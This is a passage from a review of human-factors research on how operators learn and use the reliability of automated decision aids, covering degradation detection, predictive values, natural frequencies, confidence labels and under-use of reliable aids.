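A mine hunter may not be able to correct it so fast. The study's participants must have had some way of noticing the aid's errors, but she may never learn whether an unmarked image held a mine. She could notice that she disagrees with the program more often than she expected, but rock makes her own answers worse too, so she can't tell which of them is at fault.

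If the manufacturer had tested mostly on rock, the stated figure would be too low for an operator working over sand. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that this kind of error lasts. A manufacturer that tests on difficult images as a precaution could therefore leave operators underestimating the aid for as long as they use it.

### When the aid changes

An aid can also get worse while the operator goes on believing a figure that used to be true. A camera may get dirty, or a software update may introduce a fault. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* gives the best measurements of how soon people notice. Its participants inspected pictures of smartphone screens for scratches with an aid's help. In each of 12 scenarios, they learned the aid's normal reliability from 60 to 100 training trials, then worked through 100 more and pressed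 a "Failure" button if they thought that it had got worse. The fitted model implies the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button:

| Starting reliability | Points lost | After 20 trials | After 60 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | 0 | under 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 | 3% | 28% | 55% |
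| 90% | 10 | 14% | 79% | 94% |

After 100 trials, nearly a third of participants would have reported a failure in a 75% reliable aid that had not changed. For a five-point drop in reliability, the reporting rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 with the 75% aid and 1.5 with the 90% aid, though participants were more reluctant to report a failure in the 90% aid.

People also differed widely in how readily they reported a loss. With the 90% aid, someone one standard deviation more reluctant than average had about a 16% chance of reporting a five-point loss after 100 trials, compared with 89% for someone one standard deviation less reluctant than average.

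Knowing the exact starting figure would not have helped the participants much. Suppose an operator knows that her aid was 90% reliable and reports a drop in reliability when it makes 15 or more errors in 100 cases. If nothing has changed, she will raise a false alarm about 7% of the time. If reliability has fallen to 85%, she will catch the drop about 54% of the time. The participants did about as well without being given a figure, raising false alarms 9% of the time and catching the drop 55% of the time. A hundred cases are too few to detect a drop this small consistently. To catch it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, she would need about 470 cases with known answers, or 4,700 reports if she checks one in ten.

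These participants were also well placed to notice a decline, because they knew the aid might get worse, had just seen its normal performance, and verified each of its outputs. In Mayer and colleagues' warehouse study, nobody mentioned a possible decline, and the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 60% for the last 40 trucks. Compliance among younger adults whose aid gave false alarms went from 35% to 34%, and among the older adults it rose from 50% to 55%. The younger adults may have reacted a little, since compliance rose by seven points in the matching group whose announcements were always correct, but that is still a very small response to a 30-point loss of reliability.

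Believing that an aid is excellent may make people even slower to recognise its faults. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Chappell (1997) in which some participants practised with a perfect version of an aid the day before everyone used one that was 90% reliable. Those who had practised, whose belief in the aid had been accurate a day earlier, were less likely to notice its first failures than people who had never used it. The analysis of the scratch inspections similarly suggests that people were reluctant to report the better aid because those who expect high reliability put early errors down to chance.

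It is less clear that a stated figure has the same effect as practice. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, all the students were told that their aid had been 90% reliable in the past, and they adjusted with a lag when its reliability fell. Without a comparison group that wasn't told the figure, the experiment can't show whether it slowed their adjustment.

### What a wrong figure costs

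An operator's belief about an aid's reliability can be wrong for days without making much difference to what she sensibly does. By the rule for cross-checking, she should check a report when an error would be more than 10 times as bad as having to make a check if she believes the aid is 90% reliable, and more than 2.5 times as bad if she believes it is 60% reliable. If an error is five times as bad as a check, she would begin by checking every report if she had heard 60% and none if she had heard 90%. Once the estimates have moved to about 68% and 75%, the thresholds are roughly three and four times. The two beliefs then lead to different behaviour only on tasks where an error is between three and four times as bad as a check. This is consistent with Barg-Walkow and Rogers's finding of a lasting difference in beliefs and little difference in use.

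An overstated figure does most of its harm early, before the operator has seen enough errors to correct for it. Mayer and colleagues point out that even a short-lived effect can be serious where a single error is catastrophic. Overstating may also make the operator lose more confidence after the first error. Mayer and colleagues review a flight experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) in which pilots who knew that their automation was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after it erred than pilots who did not know.

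An understated figure mostly leads to extra checks, which are sometimes worth making. In the warehouse, a participant gained 100 points for sending off a full truck and lost 200 for sending one that wasn't full, so obeying a false alarm made a difference of 300 points. If false alarms made the aid 90% reliable, obeying every announcement without looking lost an average of about 30 points per truck. Looking inside made a younger adult lose at most one package, a difference of 20 points. For participants whose aid gave false alarms, checking was therefore the better policy even at the aid's true reliability, and the misleadingly low description encouraged it. Mayer and colleagues warn that telling new users about possible errors can inappropriately reduce their dependence on an aid, but for these participants, at least, less dependence was appropriate.

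The low figure could be more harmful when people choose whether to use an aid at all. Wickens and Dixon estimated that aids begin to help at about 70% reliability, so 60% is below that level and 75% is above it. A buyer who read 60% would have good reason to reject the aid, and would then have no experience to correct the mistake. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants had already been given the aid, so we can infer little about that decision from the small differences in how they used it.

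## Which reliability figure should operators be told, and in what form?

An operator can misread even an accurate, up-to-date reliability figure, for example by mistaking a hit rate for a PPV. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested how much the choice of figure matters. Sixty students did the task that Schuler later used, keeping a drifting circle on target while an aid helped them find people in photographs. Each student used two aids for 50 trials each, 15 of which contained a threat. One group of 20 was told each aid's overall reliability, another its predictive values, and a third its hit and correct-rejection rates.

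| Figure | Less reliable aid | More reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 74% | 90% |
| PPV / NPV | 54% / 92% | 78% / 97% |
| Hit rate / correct-rejection rate | 87% / 69% | 93% / 89% |

To make sure the students understood their figures, Du and colleagues had each one calculate the assigned type of figure from an example until they got it right. The values stayed on the screen throughout, and the students saw their scores after every trial. Nobody was told the base rate. Every group received a figure, so the experiment compares the figures with each other but not with giving no figure.

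The table gives the averages. Blind compliance and blind reliance again mean acting on the aid's output without looking. A trial was worth up to 15 points, 10 of them for tracking.

| | Overall reliability | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable aid** | | | |
| Trust (0–100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Blind compliance | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Blind reliance | 47% | 84% | 38% |
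| Total score per trial | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **More reliable aid** | | | |
| Trust (0–100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Blind compliance | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Blind reliance | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score per trial | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The type of figure had no significant effect on trust, compliance or detection accuracy. It did affect reliance, which was highest with predictive values, and total score, which was lowest with hit and correct-rejection rates. Nearly all the difference in score came from tracking. Students who knew that the aid was usually right when it was silent spent less time checking its silences and more time on the joystick. Students told the overall reliability scored almost as well as those told predictive values, and the difference was not significant.

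### Why predictive values helped

When the aid stays silent, the operator needs to know how often a silence hides a threat. The less reliable aid has an NPV of 92%, so 8 silences in 100 hide one. If she is told the aid is "74% reliable" and applies that figure to silences, she will expect 26 in 100 to hide a threat. If she mistakes the correct-rejection rate for the NPV, she will expect 31. The three groups' reliance rates, 84%, 47% and 38%, fall as these expected numbers of hidden threats rise.

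To do better with the hit and correct-rejection rates, she would have to guess the base rate of 30% and then calculate

NPV = 0.686 × 0.70 / (0.686 × 0.70 + 0.133 × 0.30) = 0.92

while keeping a circle on a target.

Misreading can't be the whole explanation, though. For the more reliable aid, a student who misread the figures would believe nearly the same thing about silences whether told an overall reliability of 90% or a correct-rejection rate of 89%. Yet the group told the overall figure relied on 80% of silences, and the group told the conditional rates relied on 60%. That gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so it may be chance. Or students may have found a pair of conditional rates too awkward to use and checked for themselves instead.

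How well the students used the aid depends on the standard. Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the ideal rates, so that a student whose aid has an NPV of 92% should rely on 92% of silences. This looks wrong, because she cannot tell the other 8% apart from the rest. If she does better by accepting one silence without looking, she does better by accepting them all. Schuler calculated the best policy for a later version of the task and also found it to be all or nothing. Accepting a silence from the less reliable aid lost at most 0.4 points on average (8% of five points), so full reliance was probably best, and the group given predictive values came closest to it.

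The choice of standard matters more for alarms. Du and colleagues conclude that students checked alarms far more often than they should have. But students who reported a threat without checking lost 2.3 points per alarm with the less reliable aid and 1.1 with the better one, and in Schuler and Yang's version of the task, checking and not checking came out about even at a loss of 1.5. By that standard, students should have checked the less reliable aid's alarms and accepted the better aid's. The predictive-value group's 18% compliance, which looks like the worst figure in the table, may be the best.

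### The same data by halves

Schuler split each 50-trial block in two and reanalysed these data to see how the students adapted. The table shows the share of alarms they followed without looking.

| | Less reliable aid, trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | More reliable aid, trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 31% | 30% | 59% | 53% |
| Predictive values | 19% | 17% | 36% | 59% |
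| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 34% | 31% | 57% | 52% |

Only the students who knew the better aid's predictive values changed much, beginning cautiously and ending up following 59% of its alarms. They may have started cautiously because they had been told "78%" about this aid, while the other groups had been told "90%" or "93%". An accurate PPV can make a good aid sound mediocre, and these students may have needed some feedback to see that its alarms were worth following. In the second half, their compliance differed between the two aids by 42 percentage points, compared with 23 and 21 in the other groups.

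This is suggestive at best. Neither the type of figure nor the half of the block had a significant effect on compliance, and the rise from 36% to 59% is the most striking of about a dozen changes one could pick out.

The results for silences are firmer. Students given predictive values relied on 82% of the less reliable aid's silences in the first 25 trials, compared with 45% and 40% in the other groups, so the figure affected behaviour almost at once. Among the 20 students given hit and correct-rejection rates, the number who checked nearly every silence from that aid rose from six in the first half to 11 in the second, although they had by then seen that a threat was rarely present when the aid was silent. With both aids, this group's score in the second half was still below the predictive-value group's score in the first.

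Predictive values barely changed behaviour in Schuler's later experiment, where the aid had a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.75. At that NPV, the aid is wrong 25% of the time when it is silent, which leaves the operator unsure whether to look. At an NPV of 0.92, it is wrong only 8% of the time when it is silent, so she has a clear reason not to look.

### Counts instead of percentages

Predictive values go out of date when the base rate changes, a drawback familiar from the mine-hunting program. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that flags 95% of bags with a threat and passes 95% of bags without one. Its PPV would be 89% in a manufacturer's test where 30% of bags contain a threat, and 16% at an airport where 1% do. Converting one figure to the other takes a calculation that most people cannot do in their heads.

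The calculation is much easier with counts:

- Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the scanner flags 95 of them.
- Of the other 9,900, it flags 495.
- So it flags 590 bags, and 95 of those contain a threat.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They are the tallies someone would get by checking the bags one at a time, and they show how rare threats are. A hit rate of 95% doesn't show this, because it describes only the bags that contain a threat.

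In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to work out the positive predictive values of four diagnostic tests. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues report that others have found the same benefit in law and education, and extend it to problems more complex than a single yes-or-no test.

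The gain from natural frequencies is usually smaller than it was for the physicians. McDowell and Jacobs sought to reconcile twenty years of such studies in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), and their full meta-analysis (2017) found that 24% of people solved these problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. About three in four people therefore still got the wrong answer with natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many of those who failed had translated the counts back into probabilities and then couldn't solve the problem. Among the 342 college students tested in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

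The advantage of counts in the medical problems may not carry over to an operator who reads "20 of 60 alarms are false". People solving those problems had to derive the PPV, and counts made that easier. A designer who writes "20 of 60" or "67% of alarms are correct" has already derived it. At most, counts may be easier to picture or remember. Schuler's students scored about the same with either form, which is consistent with counts adding little.

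Counts should help most when operators are given the hit and false-alarm rates and have to adjust for local conditions themselves. Du and colleagues suggest both giving operators the base rate and using natural frequencies as next steps. It may be simpler for the aid to do the arithmetic and display a PPV for the place where it is working. That requires a decent estimate of how common threats are there. If the estimate is 1% and the truth is 2%, the scanner will show a PPV of 16% when the real one is 28%. An officer would still be closer to the truth with 16% than with the 89% from the test report.

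### Exact or rough, successes or errors

Designers must also decide how exact to be. Avril's *Providing different levels of accuracy about the reliability of automation* (2022) is about how this choice affects operators' performance. Du and colleagues report that participants in Bagheri and Jamieson's flight task were told the automation would catch "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of malfunctions. The second phrase is exact enough for most purposes, because automation that catches 51% misses 49 malfunctions in 100 and automation that catches 55% misses 45. The first phrase could mean 99% or 95%, and automation that catches 95% misses five times as many malfunctions as automation that catches 99%. Vague wording may partly explain why the information did not help.

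The better the aid, the more exact the figure needs to be. Suppose an operator hears "about 90%" and takes it to mean anything from 85% to 95%. At 85%, she should check a report if an error is at least 7 times as bad as a check, and at 95%, if it is at least 20 times as bad. She needs a narrower range if her task falls between those two thresholds. If an error is 50 times as bad as a check, she should check in any case.

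The number of test cases also limits how precisely a designer can honestly state an aid's reliability. A measured reliability of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 2.2 points with 100, so reporting "94.8%" would be falsely precise with either sample.

A designer can state the same reliability as a success rate or an error rate. "One error in 100" and "one error in 20" sound more different than "99% correct" and "95% correct", which is a reason to state errors for very good aids. There is some evidence that hearing about errors doesn't put people off, since Dzindolet and colleagues' participants and the informed mine hunters both thought better of an aid afterwards. But neither experiment described one aid both ways, so people might have been even more favourable after hearing the success rate. Dzindolet and colleagues' participants also heard the error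 count only after seeing 200 pictures, so they may have remembered more errors than there had been and been pleasantly surprised by the true number.

### One figure, or a new one for every case

An operator can't tell from any fixed reliability figure which of an aid's reports are wrong. It helps somewhat if the aid rates its confidence in each report. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions and was right on 75% of them. For about half of the 131 students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). The students learned these percentages in training, since people may not guess what such labels mean.

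The students followed the advice more often when it was labelled high confidence. They accepted 91% of correct advice when confidence was high and 87% when it was lower, but they also rejected less of the incorrect advice, 64% compared with 74%. These effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy over all missions, calculated from the acceptance rates, was about 85% with the labels and 84% without.

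The students had little to gain from the labels. In unaided practice they were right about 83% of the time. If such a student combined the aid's advice with her own judgement optimally, and the two were independent, she would reach 86.5% knowing only that the aid is right 75% of the time. With the labels she would reach 92.6% on high-confidence missions and 83.5% on the rest, or 88.1% overall. Perfect use of the labels would therefore have added about 1.6 percentage points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Tatasciore and colleagues read their result as showing no net benefit from confidence information. That is right for these labels, but the result is weak evidence about more informative ones.

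Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots decided how to respond to icing with help from an aid. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the changing confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the overall reliability. Some of them rejected every low-confidence recommendation, which seems reasonable even though one in four of those recommendations was right.

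Other results are mixed. Bartlett and McCarley tested a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 and a percentage with people judging whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. They found no benefit from any of the three. Graded alarms, which add levels such as "warning" between "danger" and "safe", did help in experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that participants in the successful experiments had a second task, so the labels may have helped them divide their attention between the tasks. This is consistent with Du's experiment, where a good figure improved the tracking score.

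Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that graded alarms can even do harm. Graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage after hearing that their aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each used both a two-way alarm and a graded one. Zhou's settings imply the following shares of images that held a forbidden item.

| Message | 70% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
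|---|---|---|
| Danger | 69% (9 of 13) | 89% (24 of 27) |
| Warning | 41% (12 of 29) | 43% (3 of 7) |
| Possible safe | 20% (7 of 35) | 22% (2 of 9) |
| Safe | 9% (2 of 23) | 2% (1 of 57) |

With the 90% aid, students reached a d′ of about 2.8 with the two-way alarm but only 1.87 with the graded one, although the aid alone had 2.56. An operator who used the grades perfectly would do at least as well with them as without them. One possible cause is that students heard the overall reliability but not the percentages in the table, so they could not know that a "warning" from a 90% reliable aid is false more often than not. They also saw only 16 uncertain messages in 100 images, against 64 with the 70% aid, so they had less chance to learn from them. But each reliability group had only six people, and Zhou leaves two of the 21 recruited students unaccounted for, so a larger experiment could well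 reverse the result.

Tatasciore and colleagues had more success with transparency. In half the missions, the display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Sensitivity rose from a d′ of 1.81 to 2.15, which corresponds to about four more correct decisions in 100. The students also decided about a second faster and rated their workload lower.

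However, the students barely improved at catching the aid's errors, rejecting 72% of incorrect advice with the sparse display and 73% with the full one. The whole improvement came from accepting more of the correct advice. The full display seems to have worked mainly by reassuring students when the aid was right. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

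Operators who are told an aid's reliability can still benefit from a transparent display, though not in every case. In a study by Gegoff and others, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants were told the aid's reliability before each block of trials. With the less reliable aid, a more transparent display made them less inclined to reject good advice and better at spotting bad advice. With the highly reliable aid, the display did not help them catch errors, and Gegoff and others suspect that participants hardly looked at it.

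## Why do people under-use a highly reliable aid even when they know how reliable it is?

An operator whose aid is right in 93% of cases can score 93% by always repeating its answers. In several experiments, people who knew that figure still scored lower because they overruled the aid too often. To measure the loss, researchers first calculate the best score an operator and an aid could reach together.

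### The best a pair can do

In signal detection theory, each case gives the operator an impression that is stronger or weaker evidence of a signal, and gives the aid a measurement of the same kind. If their errors are independent, she decides best by multiplying each piece of evidence by the d′ of its source, adding the two, and answering "yes" when the total is high enough. The sensitivity of the pair is then

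d′(pair) = √[d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²]

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 is right 77% of the time alone, and an aid with a d′ of 3.0 is right 93% of the time. Together they can reach a d′ of √(2.25 + 9) = 3.35, or 95% correct. If the operator weighted her own judgment and the aid's equally, they would reach (1.5 + 3.0)/√2 = 3.18, or 94%.

Both scores require an aid that displays how strong its evidence is. Most aids report only "yes" or "no", so the operator should shift her response bias after each report, using the formula that applied to soldiers facing an "unknown" target. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to a 2026 experiment on under-use, gives the full calculation and an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar, which subtracts 0.3 × d′(operator) × d′(aid) under the square root. For this pair the result is a d′ of 3.15, or about 94% correct.

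The table compares these strategies with cruder ones, for this operator and for a better one with a d′ of 2.0.

| Strategy | Operator right 77% alone | Operator right 84% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weight both sources by their d′ | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Weight both sources equally | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| Make the best use of a plain yes-or-no report | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Always follow the aid | 93.3% | 93.3% |
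| Probability matching: follow the aid on 93% of cases, own answer on the rest | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 85.3% | 88.7% |

The 77% operator can score at most two points higher than she would by always following the aid. She can lose much more by overruling it carelessly, as the coin toss lowers her score by ten points.

### Orange or blue

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with these benchmarks in three experiments with 113 participants in Australia. Each image was a random mix of orange and blue pixels with slightly more of one colour, and participants had to say which. They practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the aid, then did 100 alone and 100 with the aid, in either order.

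The instructions told participants that, in testing, the aid had been "correct 93% of the time and incorrect 7% of the time". After every image, they also learned whether their own answer was correct, which showed them whether the aid had been right, since there were only two possible answers. They still under-used the aid. Because every participant got both the figure and the feedback, the experiments can't show whether the figure helped.

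In all three experiments, participants judged about 84% of images correctly without the aid and 90% with it, but they would have scored 93% by copying it. Pooling the experiments, Bartlett and McCarley found that the aid raised d′ by 0.54 on average. Participants' d′ was still 0.29 lower than if they had always gone with the better of the two sources, their own judgment and the aid's, and 0.69 lower than if they had made the best use of a yes-or-no report. The closest prediction came from probability matching, which gave a d′ 0.11 too high. The prediction for a coin toss was 0.27 too low.

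Shared errors may have held down the mine hunters' scores, but they can't explain this shortfall. A computer drew the evidence for Bartlett and McCarley's aid at random from a distribution that depended only on the correct answer, not on the images, so the aid's errors were independent of the participants'.

In two of the three experiments, participants also saw a rating of the strength of the aid's evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". They knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not by how much. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated the ratings, an aid showing 2.14 is right 99.8% of the time and one showing 0.2 is right only 65% of the time. A participant who judged for herself when the rating was below 0.5 and otherwise followed the aid would have been right on about 96% of images. Yet d′ rose about as much in the experiments with ratings (0.48 and 0.58)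 as in the one without (0.55). Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the ratings to avoid the effort of reading and remembering them.

Rewording the ratings did not help either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested two kinds of verbal description as well as numbers, and none of these formats worked, according to Bartlett's 2018 thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, which includes this work.

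The shortfall also occurs in tasks that do not use coloured dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it in security screening. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and their scores with an aid were again closest to those of the least efficient strategies.

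### Better aids, larger losses

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance, but people fell well short of the best score attainable with those aids, while they came close to the best score attainable with the 60% aid. Bartlett describes the task as the same one used in the earlier experiments. If the instructions were also the same, participants knew how reliable their aid was.

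One constant habit could produce this whole pattern, without people treating good aids any worse than bad ones. The habit might be adjusting too little to the aid's advice. In the 2017 data, participants had a response bias of −0.54 after the aid reported "orange", when −1.19 would have been best, and +0.60 after it reported "blue", when +1.19 would have been best. They leaned towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have, which amounts to answering as if the aid were right about 78% of the time.

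The table shows how well an operator who is right 84% of the time on her own would do with the aid's yes-or-no reports if she always adjusted half as far as she should.

| Aid's reliability | Ignores the aid | Adjusts half as far as she should | Adjusts fully | Lost by adjusting half as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 0.1 points |
| 85% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 1.4 points |
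| 96% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 1.8 points |

An operator who never used the aid would lose only half a point with the 60% aid but more than 12 points with the 96% aid. Many people make the opposite mistake with weak aids and follow them too much.

*Leaving money on the table* (2026) tested this idea on 127 people, along with the prediction that people also fall further short when the task is harder. Each participant worked at one level of difficulty with an aid of one level of reliability. Performance with the aid was below the optimum throughout, and the gap was largest with the most reliable aid, and also with the hardest task.

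The result for difficulty also follows from too small an adjustment. By the formula for the ideal bias, an operator should rely on the aid more when she can see less. Suppose she always uses a bias of 0.57, the average in the 2017 experiments, with a 93% reliable aid. If her d′ is 2.0, she will score 92%, two and a half points below the best possible score. If the task is harder and her d′ is 1.0, she will score 83%, whereas she would score 93% by following the aid every time.

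So the thing to explain is why people who know that an aid is very good adjust to it only part of the way.

### Expecting a perfect machine

One possibility is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and lose trust in them when they see an error. Dzindolet and colleagues found this in three studies of students looking for camouflaged soldiers in slides. The students first considered the aids trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing them make errors, they distrusted even the reliable ones.

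Telling people how reliable an aid is should prevent dashed expectations, because someone who has heard "93%" knows to expect about seven errors in every 100 cases. The participants with the orange and blue images all knew the aid would make errors, and almost all of them had seen it fail before the real test began, since the chance that a 93% reliable aid makes no errors in 50 practice images is under 3%. They still overruled it too often. Dashed expectations may matter a good deal for operators who have heard no figure, but they are unlikely to be the main cause here.

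Dzindolet and colleagues also found that telling students why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on the aid more. This happened even when it wasn't warranted, so the explanation can't have worked by giving students a better idea of how often the aid was right. Perhaps it made the errors seem forgivable. The transparent display that Tatasciore and colleagues tested also seems to have worked mainly by reassuring students.

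The orange and blue experiments also included a brief explanation of this kind. Participants read that the aid tested the chemistry of each sample and could make mistakes just as a human judge could. It would be worth knowing whether a more specific explanation of which samples the test gets wrong, and why, would have worked better.

### Errors on easy cases

An operator may excuse an aid for missing a half-buried mine but not for marking an obvious rock as a mine. She may think that an aid that gets an easy case wrong can't be much use on hard ones. This is reasonable if the same cases are hard for both of them. A human colleague who makes a mistake on an easy case probably is worse on hard ones. But a program that measures something different from what she sees will fail on different cases, and some of these will look easy to her.

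The orange and blue aid failed on about seven images in 100, and a participant who was right 84% of the time would have got about six of those right herself, so nearly all of the aid's errors would have looked avoidable to her. On her own, she would also have got 16 images in 100 wrong, and the aid would have been right on about 15 of those. The feedback made both facts equally available. The aid's errors were probably more memorable, though Bartlett and McCarley didn't ask about this.

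The best evidence against this explanation comes from Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*. Students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, or judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with recommendations from an algorithm. The researchers told them it was 70% accurate. Half of the images were easy, and the typical student got about 95% of them right. The other half were hard, and the typical student got about 52% right, barely better than guessing. The algorithm was equally accurate on both kinds, so students often saw it fail on images they almost always got right.

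The students ignored the algorithm on the easy images and relied on it for the hard ones, so its errors on easy images had not ruined its reputation with them. This was the best policy available. It would make the typical student right on about 82.5% of images when the algorithm gave a recommendation, compared with 73.5% if she always used her own judgement and 70% if she always followed the algorithm.

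This result seems to conflict with *Leaving money on the table*, where people did not depend on the aid more when the task was hard. The study designs probably explain the difference. Liang's students saw easy and hard images side by side and could compare them. The 2026 participants each had only one level of difficulty, so those with the hard task had nothing to compare it with. Liang's hard images were also almost impossible to judge, and it's easier to give up a guess than a judgement that is right 80% of the time.

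### Dislike of algorithms

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms them, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Liang and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and others (2015) in which people saw both the algorithm's recommendations and the right answers, and many still avoided the algorithm even though it performed better than they did.

The aversion might be to algorithms as such, or to taking anybody's advice. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, had people screen X-ray images with two advisers at once, an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants under-used both. People also discount advice from other people, then, which suggests that a good part of the disuse in these experiments has nothing to do with machines. (The two advisers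 sometimes contradicted each other, which may have lowered the standing of both.)

There is some evidence that telling people how well an algorithm performs can overcome their dislike of it. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Bigman and Gray (2018) in which people preferred a human doctor to an algorithm that performed equally well, but switched when told that the algorithm would do better. However, the participants made a single choice between two advisers in a story, and they had no opinion of their own about the diagnosis to weigh against the advice. An operator who looks at the images herself has an opinion about every case.

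### The accuracy that nobody states

To decide whether to rely on an aid, an operator must know her own accuracy as well as the aid's, and the designer can't state her accuracy in the manual. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, she will reasonably ignore an aid she knows is 93% reliable.

Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and others (1986) in which people looked at students' grades in three subjects and guessed who had made the honours roll. Participants also had a simple rule that was 70% accurate, which was to say yes to anyone with two or more A's. Some were warned that most people could not beat 70% and that people who tried did much worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by sticking to it.

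The warning fairly clearly failed because each participant could think herself better than most people. Liang and colleagues also suggest that some may have taken it as a challenge. Oddly, participants who received feedback departed from the rule more than those who didn't. With feedback, they saw a 70% accurate rule fail three times in ten, and the failures may have seemed to follow a pattern that a clever person could spot.

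Job experience may make under-use worse. Liang and colleagues review studies in which knowledgeable people rejected advice more often than laypeople did, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Some of this rejection would be justified, since experts have less to gain from advice. But Liang and colleagues also cite research on overconfidence among doctors, which suggests that experts overrate themselves too.

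Participants would have had to overestimate their own accuracy considerably to justify under-using an aid as good as Bartlett and McCarley's. They were right on 84% of images, and feedback on 100 images alone would have let them estimate that to within about four points. A participant's estimate would have to be nine points too high for her to rate herself equal to the aid. However, the feedback came one image at a time, so participants had to keep their own tally to learn their accuracy. In the experiment with points, they also saw a running score, but this did not clearly improve their use of the aid.

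A participant who counted only her disagreements with the aid would also have got a worse impression of it. In 100 images they would disagree on about 21, and the aid would be right on 15 of those, or 72%, although it is right on 93% of all images. She could easily feel that the aid was less reliable than the instructions had claimed and that she was doing nearly as well as it was.

Liang's results suggest telling operators both the aid's accuracy and their own. The experiments gave students training and summary feedback about their own performance, and students with more chances to learn came to rely on the algorithm more. These students also checked its recommendations and experimented with it more, which fits the idea that they were working out when they needed it. Telling an operator "The aid is right on 93% of images, and you were right on 84% in practice" leaves much less room for wishful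 thinking than a warning about most people.

### Following the aid as often as it is right

Suppose a wheel is 70% green and 30% purple, and someone must guess the colour of each of ten spins. Always guessing green wins seven times on average. Many people instead guess green seven times and purple three, which is called probability matching and wins only 5.8 times on average.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants had a d′ close to what matching would give. Schuler's meta-analysis of many experiments also found group averages like those matching would produce. For every 10-point increase in an aid's PPV, people blindly followed 7.4 percentage points more of its alarms, and for every 10-point increase in NPV, they blindly relied on 8.9 percentage points more of its silences.

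But some of matching's other predictions are wrong. A person who follows the aid at random 93% of the time would have an extreme response bias towards whatever the aid had just reported, whereas the participants' bias was far milder. Matching also predicts too small a loss of accuracy. For a person who is right 84% of the time alone, it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points compared with always following the aid, and the participants were about three points below that.

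Another version of matching fits the scores better. The aid was right in 72% of its disagreements with participants, and a participant who matched that rate by deferring to the aid in 72% of them would score about 90.5%, almost exactly what people did score. Bartlett and McCarley did not test this version, but they did fit a model in which each person defers in a fixed share of disagreements, and that share can differ between people. The estimated shares were spread about evenly from 0% to 100%, with no cluster at 93%, 72% or anywhere else.

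The averages may therefore combine people who behaved very differently, like the students in Schuler and Yang's study, most of whom ended up following either nearly all alarms without looking or hardly any.

A stated reliability figure can't correct probability matching. A person who matches understands the figure but uses it badly, and without it she would have no number to match. She needs advice to bet on the likelier side every time unless she has good evidence of her own.

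### Moving only part of the way

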